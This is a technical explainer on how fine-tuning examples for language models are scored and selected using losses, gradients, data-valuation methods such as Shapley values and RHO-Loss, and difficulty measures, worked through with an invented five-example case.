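# Scoring fine-tuning examples by learnability, challenge and alignment with a target

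## What can be measured for each example during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a very large body of general text. It uses far fewer examples, which developers choose to give the model a particular skill or manner, such as answering questions or writing code. In supervised fine-tuning, which *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes in its standard form, each example pairs a prompt with the response the model should give. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions) that determine its behaviour, so that it assigns those responses a higher probability.

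Public collections of such pairs are now large, but not every pair helps a model. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) selected examples from a pool of about 270,000 and found that training on a well-chosen 5% often produced a better model than training on the whole pool. To find that 5%, a developer needs a score for each example. Some scores use quantities that training already produces: how badly the model currently does on an example, and how its parameters would have to change for it to do better. The way these quantities change over a run is called training dynamics.

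### Loss and gradient

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces roughly the size of a short word. At each position in the response it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token the example really contains. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. Averaging over the n tokens of the response y, given the prompt x, yields the loss of the whole example:

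ℓ = −(1/n) · [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

A three-token answer with the probabilities just given has a loss of 1.03. A loss of 0.20 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.82 per token, a loss of 2.00 to 0.14, and a loss of 3.00 to 0.05. *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same average loss to measure how well an example suits the model at a given moment. According to the paper, the whole scale shifts during training, so a fixed cut-off soon loses its meaning.

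Developers usually set the loss on prompt tokens to zero because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the model should learn to produce the response, not to predict the user's question. Averaging the loss over the response tokens can also hide a small but important mistake. If a 200-token solution has one wrong token, and the model assigns that token a very low probability (a loss of 6, say), the mistake adds only 0.03 to the example's loss.

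The gradient carries more information. It is a vector with one entry for each trainable parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Training moves the parameters θ the opposite way, by a step that depends on the learning rate η:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇ℓ(z; θₜ)

Here z is the example and ∇ℓ is its gradient at step t. In practice, each step averages the gradients of a batch of examples, and most developers use Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale each entry based on earlier gradients. The gradient's direction shows which parameters the example would change and whether it would raise or lower them. Its size, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, shows how large the change would be. Comparing losses alone can miss conflicts between examples, because two examples with equal losses can have opposite gradients, so that learning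 one partly undoes learning the other.

The gradient of a text example is the average of its token gradients. Xia and colleagues found that its size shrinks as the response gets longer, so a score that relies on raw gradient size will favour short answers.

Gradients also take more compute and storage than losses. Computing a loss takes one forward pass, which is one run of the example through the model. In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) use only forward passes to choose among several responses to the same prompt, keeping the one to which the model assigns the highest probability before fine-tuning. Computing a gradient also requires a backward pass, and the result must then be stored. To make the gradients smaller, Xia and colleagues trained only a small add-on with less than 2% as many parameters as the model, and used random projection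 to compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers. Loading gradients can still be slow after such compression. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) timed an existing method on 233,000 training examples and 1,000 queries, and found that loading the gradients took 96% of the 211-second run.

### Checkpoints, warm-up runs and target sets

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. An example's loss trajectory is the sequence of its losses at successive checkpoints, and the gradient of each loss can also be computed. Xia and colleagues saved a checkpoint after each of four epochs (full passes through the training data).

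This is circular, because the checkpoints depend on the training data, which the scores are meant to select. The usual solution is a warm-up run, a short training run done only to collect signals. Xia and colleagues trained on a random 5% of their pool, scored every example in the pool with the resulting checkpoints, and then trained on the examples they had selected. Selection worked less well without the warm-up. The warm-up can also use a smaller proxy model in place of the one the developer intends to train.

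In a warm-up of this kind, the model never trains on 95% of the pool. If the loss on one of those examples falls, it is because the model learned something useful from other examples, which is different from learning the example itself.

The last requirement is a target set, a small, trusted collection of examples that represents what the model should become good at. Averaging the gradients of these examples gives a target gradient. Xia and colleagues used only 285 examples to represent an exam covering 57 subjects, 69 for a group of reasoning tasks, and nine for question answering in nine languages. With one example per language, any oddity in that example directly affects the scores.

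### What an example is worth

A score is only as good as its agreement with what the example really does for the model, and that needs a definition. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, start from the simplest one. Let V(D) be the performance of a model after training on the dataset D. The leave-one-out value of example i is the performance lost by removing it:

value(i) = V(D) − V(D − {i})

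For fine-tuning with a target set, V can be the negative of the loss on that set, so a harmful example has a negative value. Ghorbani and Zou stress that an example's value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the data. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) still describes leave-one-out retraining as the most direct and conceptually faithful approach.

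This measure has a known fault, though, which *Absolute Shapley Value* (2020) illustrates with duplicates. If the dataset contains an exact copy of an example, removing the original may change nothing, because the copy still provides the same information. Both then get a value of zero, however useful their content.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, repairs this by asking what the example adds to every possible subset of the other data. For a dataset of N examples:

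Shapley value of z = (1/N) · Σ over k = 0 … N−1 of [the average of V(S ∪ {z}) − V(S) over all subsets S of size k that leave z out]

Suppose the dataset consists of two identical examples, and training on either one or both raises performance from 0 to 1. Each example adds 1 when it joins the empty set and 0 when it joins the other example, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The two values add up to the whole gain. Ghorbani and Zou show that, up to a constant factor, this is the only rule that gives zero to an example that never changes performance, gives equal values to examples that always contribute equally, and, when V is a sum of several scores, gives each example the sum of its values under those scores.

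The researchers also tested the Shapley value on three datasets with mislabelled examples, using a different type of model for each. They inspected the data from the lowest value upwards to see how soon the bad labels turned up. Inspecting by Shapley value found them soonest in all three datasets. Leave-one-out did reasonably well with logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and about as well as random inspection with the other two models.

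### The cost of an exact answer

Leave-one-out values for a pool of 270,000 examples would take 270,001 training runs, one on the full pool and one for each omission. The Shapley value requires a run for every subset, and N examples have 2ᴺ subsets. Five examples need 32 runs, while 270,000 need a number of runs with more than 81,000 digits. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Local Shapley* that the exact computation is #P-hard, so no efficient method is known. Ghorbani and Zou estimated the value by adding examples in random orders, recording each gain, and stopping once the gains became negligible, but measuring each gain still requires a training run.

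A second difficulty is that training involves chance, in the order of the data and often in the starting parameters, so two runs on the same data give different models. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) treats the output of any one run as an expected value plus noise, and describes averaging over five or more runs as common practice. Five may be far too few for measuring the effect of a single example. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), retraining noise often overshadows the effect of removing one example. If the standard deviation between runs is ten times the effect, it takes 800 runs with the example and 800 without it to bring the standard error of the difference down to half the effect.

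*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) argues for measuring the noise between training runs as well. In a small regression task from the paper, removing one example shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions of retrained models vary much more. A value based on average performance would largely miss this effect.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes every source of randomness in training and estimates how the result of that particular run would change with different data. It gives each training example a weight and computes, working backwards through every training step, how the final loss responds to each weight. Ilyas and Engstrom tested this by fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a model of about two billion parameters, and then retraining it without random 1% portions of the data. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with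 the real changes in loss, while two established estimates did no better than guessing.

For each test example, the method takes three to five times as much compute as a training run. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, point out that one pass of the method can also handle a weighted sum of many predictions, such as the average loss on a target set. That makes it practical for studying a finished run. It is awkward for selecting data, because the developer must first train on the whole pool to learn which part of it was worth training on.

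These methods also don't always work. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, a harder setting than fine-tuning. Over a full run, the predictions correlated with retraining at only 0.17 to 0.22. Over stretches of 100 steps, with a larger model, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.99. But the rankings of individual blocks of text from two runs with different random seeds were almost unrelated, so part of what these methods measure depends on the seed.

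### Scores from a single run

Training-dynamics scores estimate what retraining would have shown from the losses and gradients of one run, or of a warm-up. They are less exact than retraining but take less compute. Many estimate influence, or the change in loss on the target set from training on one example. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) applies the Shapley value to each update separately, using products of gradients instead of retraining, and adds up the results. In tests on GPT-2, an early and small language model, the simplest version ran almost as fast as ordinary training, and its estimate of the loss change in a single update was generally within 10%.

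Over many updates the errors build up. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared such estimates with a form of leave-one-out that drops an example from one update and replays the rest of the run unchanged. They used Llama 3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, fine-tuned on the instruction collection Alpaca. A standard method, whose formula assumes plain gradient descent, reached rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.33, depending on the learning rate. A version that followed AdamW, the optimiser used in the run, reached 0.28 to 0.67 and did best at the lowest learning rate. Both versions trace how a change carries through later steps, but many scores that need less compute ignore this. Lee and colleagues tested one such score, a product of gradients at a single checkpoint, and found almost no correlation with retraining.

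A training-dynamics score only roughly indicates the value of any one example. Selecting examples by score may still produce a good subset, since a subset can be good even if many of its examples are misjudged, but adding up individual scores ignores how examples interact. The practical test is whether a model trained on the selected examples does better than one trained on a random selection of the same size.

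### Three questions about an example

The scores in use answer different questions, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as rival answers to one.

- **Can the model learn it?** Learnability is how much of an example's loss training can remove.
- **Is it hard?** Challenge, also called difficulty or hardness, is how much trouble the example gives the model at a given moment, usually read from its loss or the size of its gradient.
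- **Does it help with the goal?** Alignment with a target is how far an update on the example also lowers the loss on the target set. The word has nothing to do here with whether a model behaves safely.

These questions come from separate lines of work, and most methods address one or two of them. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026), a survey of the field, lists nine properties for judging training data. The list includes difficulty and value as separate properties but does not include learnability.

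An invented case shows how the answers can differ. The model has only two trainable parameters, so every gradient is a pair of numbers, and we track five candidate examples across four checkpoints. The target gradient at checkpoint 1 is (1, 0).

| Example | Loss at checkpoint 0 | Loss at checkpoint 1 | Loss at checkpoint 2 | Loss at checkpoint 3 | Gradient at checkpoint 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
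| A, already known | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 | (0.05, 0.05) |
| B, useful | 2.00 | 1.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| C, hard but sound | 3.00 | 2.90 | 2.60 | 2.10 | (0.9, 1.2) |
| D, wrong answer | 3.00 | 3.05 | 2.95 | 3.00 | (−1.2, 1.6) |
| E, from an unrelated task | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | (0, 1) |

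## Learnability: how much of an example's loss training can remove

How learnable an example seems depends heavily on what the model trains on. In the invented case above, training lowered the loss on example B from 2.00 to 0.50 and left the loss on example D, the wrong answer, at 3.00, so B seems learnable and D does not. However, a large model can fit almost any answer if it trains on it often enough. A model can lower its loss on an example by training on that example or by learning the same pattern from other examples. Researchers have built scores on each idea, and the scores differ most on wrong answers, which developers want to keep out.

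### Reducible holdout loss

*Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) measures what a model can learn about an example from other data. At each training step, its method, RHO-Loss (reducible holdout loss), draws a large random batch, typically 320 examples, scores all of them, and trains on the 32 with the highest scores. The method also needs a held-out set, which comes from the same source as the training data but which the main model does not train on.

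The ideal choice at each step is the example that would most lower the loss on the held-out set. Finding it by trial and error would require updating and evaluating the model separately for every candidate, but Bayes' rule makes it possible to avoid this.

Let D be the data the model has trained on so far, and let H be the held-out set, with prompts X and responses Y. For a candidate with prompt x and response y, the aim is to make this quantity as small as possible:

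−log p(Y | X, D, x, y)

Bayes' rule swaps the roles of the candidate's response and the held-out responses:

p(Y | X, D, x, y) = p(y | x, H, D) · p(Y | X, x, D) / p(y | x, X, D)

The next step assumes that a prompt without its response carries no information about how to answer other prompts. The candidate's prompt x then drops out of the second factor, and the held-out prompts X drop out of the denominator:

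p(Y | X, D, x, y) = p(y | x, H, D) · p(Y | X, D) / p(y | x, D)

Now take negative logarithms, and write L(y | x; D) for the loss on the candidate of a model trained on D:

new holdout loss = current holdout loss − [L(y | x; D) − L(y | x; D, H)]

The current holdout loss is the same for every candidate, so the best candidate has the largest difference in the brackets. That difference is the candidate's current loss minus its loss under a model that has also trained on the held-out set.

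The swap works because learning either the candidate response or the held-out responses changes the probability of the other by the same factor. Suppose the model gives the candidate a probability of 0.2, the held-out responses 0.5, and both together 0.15. Learning the held-out responses raises the candidate's probability from 0.2 to 0.15/0.5 = 0.3. Learning the candidate raises the probability of the held-out responses from 0.5 to 0.15/0.2 = 0.75. Both probabilities grow by a factor of 1.5, so both losses fall by 0.41. A developer can therefore find out how much learning the candidate would lower the loss on the held-out set by measuring how much learning the held-out set lowers the loss on the candidate.

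One expense remains. The second term needs a model trained on D and H together, and D grows at every step. Mindermann and colleagues replace it with a model trained on H alone:

RHO score = L(y | x; D) − L(y | x; H)

The second term, the irreducible loss, is computed once for each example before the main training begins. An example the model already knows has a low first term, so it scores low. A wrong answer has a high first term, but its second term is also high because nothing in the held-out data helps predict it. The same is true of an unusual example that resembles little in the held-out set.

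### What each shortcut costs

The assumption about prompts is fairly safe in fine-tuning, because the loss usually excludes prompt tokens and so the model learns nothing from a prompt alone. If prompts did contain information about each other's answers, the score would not include it.

The other shortcuts are more drastic. To measure their effect, Mindermann and colleagues built a nearly exact version of the score for a set of handwritten digits in which 10% of the labels were wrong. This version used five networks, which they retrained to convergence after every batch. They then added the shortcuts one at a time and compared how the examples ranked with their rankings under the nearly exact version.

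Bayes' rule assumes that a model updates fully on each piece of data, but a gradient step updates it only slightly. The rank correlation was 0.75 with one network instead of five, and 0.76 with a single gradient step per batch. The method could keep choosing the same bad example. If the main model and the holdout model each take a small step on a wrong answer, both losses fall slightly, the gap between them stays wide, and the example scores high again in the next epoch.

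Freezing the holdout model lowered the correlation to 0.63, but it also fixes this problem, since only the first term can then fall. On an image dataset with 20% wrong labels, the frozen version took 80 epochs to reach an accuracy that the updated version reached in 100, and its final accuracy was higher (88.6% against 86.1%). When a cruder approximation trains the better model, the derivation motivates the score more than it proves it right. Freezing also has a drawback. Because the holdout model isn't trained on D, an example that builds on both D and H can look irreducible when it isn't.

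Using a holdout model with a quarter of the parameters lowered the correlation to 0.51. If the large model can learn an example but the small one can't, the example's irreducible loss will be too high and the method will skip it. The score can also turn negative once the main model outperforms the holdout model, but this does no harm as long as the examples are still ranked correctly.

The method also scores each candidate in a batch separately, although the derivation covers adding only one example. So two near-copies can both score high even if the second adds almost nothing.

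Despite all this, RHO-Loss performed well. On Clothing-1M, a collection of a million web images with many wrong labels, it took two epochs to match the best accuracy that random selection reached in 50. Its final accuracy was 72%, compared with 70% for random selection, even though the holdout model was only 62% accurate. On a test of grammatical judgement, RHO-Loss reached 75% accuracy in 3 epochs, while random selection took 34. But every model in these experiments was a classifier choosing one label from a short list, which is very different from a language model writing a 200-token answer.

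Counting epochs also overstates the method's savings because it leaves out the compute used for scoring. Scoring ten candidates for each one used takes ten forward passes, and a forward pass takes about a third as much compute as a full training pass, so scoring takes over three times as much compute as the update. Extra machines can reduce the delay, but the total compute stays the same. Mindermann and colleagues still report a 2.7-fold saving in total operations on Clothing-1M. *No Train No Gain* (2023), which tested RHO-Loss on language models, notes that the method also requires compute to train the holdout model and run it over the whole training set. It excludes this compute from its totals because it can be spread over many training runs, but a developer who fine-tunes once would need all of it for a single run.

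### The drop from before to after fine-tuning

A simpler score needs no held-out set. In *LoBaSS* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tune a model on the whole candidate pool, then compare each example's loss before and after. They want to leave out examples with a low loss both times, because the model already knew them, and examples with a high loss both times, because they are beyond it. The ones to keep start high and end low. The drop, ℓ(before) − ℓ(after), meets all three wishes, at least roughly. Applied to the invented case, with the relative drop (the drop divided by the starting loss) alongside, it gives:

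| Example | Loss before | Loss after | Drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, already known | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| B, useful | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| C, hard but sound | 3.00 | 2.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| D, wrong answer | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| E, from an unrelated task | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.75 |

B and E tie on both measures, although only B helps with the target, which neither formula takes into account. C scores low partly because training stopped while its loss was still falling. Seeing this requires the full loss trajectory, not just its two endpoints.

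Zhou and colleagues found that ranking by the plain drop in loss put too many examples with a high final loss near the top. If an example's loss falls from 6.0 to 4.2, its drop of 1.8 is larger than B's, but the model still gives its tokens a typical probability of only 1.5%. Dividing the drop by the starting loss reduces the example's score to 0.30.

A later version of the work, *DavIR* (2023), by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, gives a second reason for the division, which is that response length affects the plain drop in loss. Tokens late in a response are easier to predict because they have more text before them, so short responses tend to start with a higher average loss, which leaves more for training to remove. On Alpaca, which has 52,000 machine-written answers, the plain drop (which the paper treats as a version of RHO-Loss) had a rank correlation of 0.75 with sequence length, ignoring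 the sign, for the small model Gemma-2B. Selecting by the plain drop therefore largely means selecting short answers. Division cut the correlation to 0.30, but on a set of programming problems it raised the correlation for the same model from 0.39 to 0.62.

Dividing the drop by the final loss instead of the initial loss would rank the examples in the same order, because both rankings depend only on the ratio of the two losses. An example whose loss falls from 0.20 to 0.05 gets a relative drop of 0.75, the same as B, even though the model had almost nothing left to learn from it. The division therefore weakens the first of the three wishes.

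One of the top-scoring examples that Zhou and colleagues list for LLaMA-7B is a request for the product of 6 and 2, with the answer written as a full sentence. The model probably did not need to learn the multiplication. The example more likely scored high because the model learned to answer in full sentences, which is how most Alpaca answers are written.

That may be the purpose of this kind of fine-tuning, and selecting examples by relative drop worked well for it. With GPT-4 as the judge, two sizes of LLaMA did about as well after training on 800 selected examples as on all 52,000. With 3,200 examples, about 6% of the pool, they did better than with the full pool, and they clearly beat models trained on random selections. Results began to decline past 10,000 examples.

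The evidence from Gemma-2B is weaker. When trained on 3,000 selected examples, the model won 10.8% of comparisons against GPT-4, compared with 10.6% for 3,000 random examples and 18.3% for the full pool. Selection overtook the full pool only at 6,000 examples, with a win rate of 20.2%, compared with 16.1% for a random set of that size. The 95% intervals for 20.2% and 18.3% overlap heavily. *DavIR* reports p-values close to zero for such differences, but it computes them with a t-test on 1,000 resamplings of the same test questions, and that procedure can make any difference look significant with enough resamples.

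On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, selection brought no clear gain. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the number of training examples. Zhou and colleagues suspect that LLaMA-7B was too weak at mathematics to do well with fewer examples, but they also say that loss may be a poor measure of whether a model has learned to reason.

### Memorisation

A more basic weakness of the before-and-after drop is that it mixes general learning with memorization, because the model that supplies the final loss was trained on the examples it scores.

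Suppose fine-tuning goes on for many more epochs, until the loss on D, the wrong answer, falls from 3.0 to 0.5. The drop is now 2.5 and the relative drop 0.83, so D scores higher than B on both measures. The model has memorised a mistake, but this raises the learnability score just as successful learning would.

A holdout model has never trained on D. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) describes its loss on an example as an estimate of the loss that would remain after training on everything except that example, and the estimate improves as the held-out set grows. Say the holdout loss is 2.9 for D and 0.6 for B. Before training, the RHO scores are then 3.0 − 2.9 = 0.1 for D and 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4 for B. If the main model later memorises D and its loss on D drops to 0.5, D's score falls to 0.5 − 2.9 = −2.4. Mindermann and colleagues tested this behaviour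 by giving random labels to 10% of their training images. Compared with random selection, selecting by high loss picked far more of the mislabelled images, and RHO-Loss picked fewer.

How much this matters depends on the length of the run. After one epoch, the model has trained on each example once, and most of the drop in loss probably comes from general learning. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) includes the plain before-and-after drop among its baselines for selecting reasoning data, and fine-tunes for five epochs, which gives the model more opportunity to memorise examples.

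Mindermann and colleagues used an easy remedy when they had no data to spare. They split the pool in two, trained one small model on each half, and had each model score the half it had not trained on. This takes no more compute than training one holdout model on the whole pool. On a standard image test, the main model then reached 90% accuracy in 47 epochs instead of 177. A model from a warm-up run can likewise score any example the run left out, because it has not trained on that example.

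However, RHO-Loss gives low scores both to wrong answers and to correct facts that appear nowhere else in the data, such as one shop's opening hours, because the holdout model can't predict either from other examples. If fine-tuning is meant to make a model memorise such isolated facts, RHO-Loss would discard the examples that contain them. Wrong answers can also look learnable if the same mistake runs consistently through the held-out set, because the holdout model learns it.

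### Estimating holdout loss without a second model

Language models can pick up a pattern from a few worked examples in their prompt, with no change to their parameters. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, use this ability in place of a holdout model. They compute the loss on a candidate twice with the same model, once as usual and once with held-out examples in the prompt:

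score = ℓ(y | x) − ℓ(y | held-out examples, x)

The score is high if the held-out examples make the candidate's response much easier to predict. The whole held-out set would not fit in a prompt, so the method picks the three held-out examples most similar to each candidate. It scores the training set once, before training starts, and keeps every example. During training, it rescales the scores within each batch to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies each example's gradient by its rescaled score. Scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4 become weights of 0, 0.5 and 1.

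Prompting a model with examples differs from training on them, so substituting one for the other needs justification. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that if the model behaved linearly near its current parameters, adding held-out examples to the prompt would amount to a small step towards the parameters that best suit the held-out set. Real models are not linear, so the support for the substitution is mostly experimental.

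Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four models with three to eight billion parameters on two datasets. GPT-4o judged which of two responses was closer to a reference answer. The models trained with weighting beat those trained ordinarily in 71% to 85% of comparisons and were roughly level with those trained using RHO-Loss, winning 47% to 54%. Weighting added about 1.5% to the training time, compared with 10% for RHO-Loss.

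The most persuasive test used GSM8K with 40% of the training solutions deliberately damaged, for instance by deleting or shuffling their steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on this data cut the share of test problems that an eight-billion-parameter Llama model solved from 75.3% to 52.8%. With RHO-Loss weights the model reached 79.5%, and with in-context weights it reached 80.0%, close to the 81.9% it reached on undamaged data. So both methods can find bad reasoning when they have 1,000 clean solutions to compare with.

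The other results need more careful interpretation because the training data in the main experiments also contained the held-out examples, and the published algorithm doesn't prevent such an example from serving as its own demonstration. The model could then copy the answer from the prompt, which would give the example a very high weight. Without the held-out set in the training data, the method still beat ordinary training in nearly nine out of ten comparisons, but it fell slightly behind RHO-Loss.

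They also tried training on the held-out set alone, in a task where the target was answers about sport. For the Llama model, the average test loss was about 2.82 after ordinary training, 2.52 after training on the 3,000 held-out examples, and 2.42 with the weighted method. Training on the held-out examples therefore gave three quarters of the weighted method's improvement over ordinary training, without scoring any examples.

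This experiment also shows that what the score measures depends on the held-out set. Mindermann and colleagues drew their held-out set from the same source as the training data, so their score mainly reflects whether an example is learnable. With a held-out set about sport, the score also reflects whether the example resembles sports answers, and could separate B from E.

### Learnability, low loss and quality

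A low loss has little room to fall, so choosing examples for low loss can conflict with choosing them for learnability. Zhang, Dai and Peng's method keeps the most probable of several responses to a prompt, so it would choose a response with a starting loss of 0.8 over one that starts at 2.0. Choosing by the plain drop in loss would probably select the second.

Their approach nonetheless worked well. In tests on mathematics and code, it beat training on the answers of a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, by up to 13.8 percentage points. The contradiction with learnability is smaller than it looks, because the prompts stayed the same and the researchers had filtered the newly generated answers for correctness. A familiar way of writing out a solution can make a hard problem easier to learn from. That doesn't mean a developer should fill a training set with problems the model can already solve.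 (In reinforcement learning, researchers often calculate learnability from how often a model succeeds at a task, which is a different quantity again.)

*DavIR* states that its score also ignores quality. One of its top-scoring examples, listed at 3.93, asks for a 3D model of a house, and the response is a placeholder tag followed by a remark that a GPT model cannot do this. A drop in loss divided by the initial loss can't exceed 1, so the listed score must use the final loss as the denominator, which means that fine-tuning removed about 80% of the loss. Stock refusals are easy to learn, so they can score high even if nobody wants the model to give them.

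The in-context score can go wrong in a similar way. In an example from Zhang, Yang and colleagues, the worse of two answers about types of facial recognition gets the higher score. The answer that scores 5.56 names four types and explains each, while the one that scores 15.40 is vaguer and includes fingerprints and iris scans, which are not facial recognition. The paper nevertheless presents the higher-scoring answer as clearer and more precise.

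## Challenge: how hard an example is for the model

Unlike learnability, which depends on how the loss changes, challenge depends only on how badly the model does on an example at a given moment, so one forward pass is often enough to measure it. It is harder to decide how to use the score to choose training examples. Some researchers recommend the hardest examples, some the easiest and some those in between, and all have experiments that support their advice.

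### Measures of difficulty

The most common measure of challenge is the loss of the response, ℓ. Many papers report it as perplexity, e^ℓ, which ranks the examples in the same order. A loss of 0.20 is a perplexity of about 1.2, and a loss of 3.00 is a perplexity of about 20, the same as if the model had chosen each token from 20 equally likely ones.

Two other measures come from image classification, where a model picks one label from a short list. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proposed the error norm (EL2N) and the gradient norm (GraNd):

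EL2N = average over training runs of ‖p − y‖

GraNd = average over training runs of ‖∇ℓ‖

Here p lists the probability the model gives to each label, y has a 1 for the correct label and a 0 for the others, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.2 and the two other labels 0.7 and 0.1. The error p − y is then (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1), and its length is 1.07. If the model gives the correct label 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, the length is 0.12. The gradient combines this error with the sensitivity of the model's outputs to its parameters, so the two scores roughly agree when that sensitivity is similar for all examples.

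Paul and colleagues averaged each score over ten training runs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they computed EL2N scores only a few epochs into training. Training on the half of the images with the highest scores worked slightly better than training on all of them.

The original paper also reported that GraNd worked before any training, on networks with random parameters. Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, could not reproduce this and traced the result to a software bug that loaded the latest checkpoint when the researchers requested the one from step 0. On untrained networks, GraNd mostly reflected the size of the input values and selected images no better than chance. Paul and colleagues have since corrected the paper. This suggests that a difficulty score needs a model that has already learned something. A pretrained language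 model usually has, though perhaps not in a field or language that was rare in its training data.

Variance of gradients (VoG) measures how much an example's gradient changes during training. The idea is that the gradients of easy examples settle early, while those of hard examples keep changing. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, adapted it from classifiers to language models. After each epoch e, they compute a gradient Gᵉ, which shows how the model's raw scores for the response tokens would react to small changes in its internal representation of the prompt. Over E epochs, the score is:

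v = average over the entries of G of (1/√E) · Σₑ (Gᵉ − mean of G over the epochs)²

VoG = (v − mean of v in the dataset) / (standard deviation of v in the dataset)

If a gradient stays constant, v is zero even when the gradient is large. Pandia and colleagues trained for three epochs, so they computed each variance from three values.

The simpler measures give these results for the invented case:

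| Example | Loss at checkpoint 0 | Mean loss over four checkpoints | Gradient norm at checkpoint 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, already known | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| B, useful | 2.00 | 1.15 | 1.0 |
| C, hard but sound | 3.00 | 2.65 | 1.5 |
| D, wrong answer | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.0 |
| E, from an unrelated task | 2.00 | 1.10 | 1.0 |

C and D tie before training. Mean loss and gradient norm both rank D first and C second, so a developer who keeps only the hardest example keeps the one with the wrong answer. Discarding from the top of the ranking removes D, but C is next, and the scores don't show where to stop. A high mean loss shows that the model does badly on an example, but not whether the cause is the model or the example.

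### The case for hard examples

The argument for training on hard examples has three steps:

- An easy example teaches the model little, because the model already gives its response a high probability.
- A hard example carries more information, because the model didn't expect it.
- So a training set made of the hardest examples beats any other set of the same size.

There is good support for the claim that easy examples teach little. Paul and colleagues derived it by asking how much removing one example from a training step could change the loss on some other example. To a first approximation, the change is at most

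η · ‖gradient of the other example‖ · ‖gradient of the removed example‖

where η is the learning rate. Example A's gradient norm is 0.07 and B's is 1.0, so the largest effect A could have on anything else in that step is 7% of the largest effect B could have. This applies to single examples, though, and thousands of small effects can add up. A low average loss can also hide one serious mistake.

The claim about information is much weaker. In information theory, an event with probability p has information content −log p, so a high-loss response does carry more information in that sense, but a random string of characters carries even more. The bound doesn't support the claim either, because it limits the size of an example's effect without showing whether the effect is good. Paul and colleagues also point out that large gradients can cancel out. In the invented case, D has the largest gradient,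 and a step on D would raise the loss on the target set.

Paul and colleagues also found that leaving out a small number of the highest-scoring images improved accuracy. The improvement was larger when they had corrupted some of the labels.

The hardest examples might not make the best training set, even if every hard example were worth more than every easy one. An example's value depends on what else is in the set, and the hardest examples may all be hard in the same way. When Paul and colleagues discarded most of the data and kept only the highest-scoring examples, accuracy dropped sharply. They suspected that this had removed whole groups of images from the training set.

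### Random selection and coverage

Pandia and colleagues tested the conclusion directly on language models. They compared five difficulty scores. Two were perplexity and VoG. Two more, confidence and variability, are the mean and standard deviation over epochs of the typical probability per token, with low confidence or high variability counting as hard. The fifth, pointwise V-usable information (PVI), measures how much the prompt helps the model predict the response:

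PVI = log₂ p(y | x) − log₂ p(y)

The probability of the response with the prompt comes from a model fine-tuned on the full examples, and the probability without it comes from a copy fine-tuned on the same responses with empty prompts. If the prompt raises the probability of the response from 0.125 to 0.5, the PVI is 2 bits. If it lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.05, the PVI is −2 bits, and the example counts as hard. An example with a wrong answer would often have a negative PVI.

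The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Social IQa covers social situations, CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge, and CosmosQA asks about what short texts imply but don't state. Training on a whole dataset raised accuracy by 12 to 25 percentage points, so good data could improve the models. For each score, the researchers trained on the hardest 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the examples and compared the results with those from random subsets of the same sizes.

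Random selection was competitive throughout and often the best method. For both models, variability was the best difficulty score on Social IQa, and VoG was the best on the other two datasets. With 50% of the data, most methods, including random selection, had levelled off close to the accuracy from training on the full dataset, so many examples added little.

To explain the result, Pandia and colleagues measured coverage. They took the internal representation of each example from the model before fine-tuning, and grouped similar examples into clusters. Let P be the share of the full dataset in each cluster, Q the share of the selected subset, and M their average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is:

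JSD = ½ Σ P · log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q · log(Q/M)

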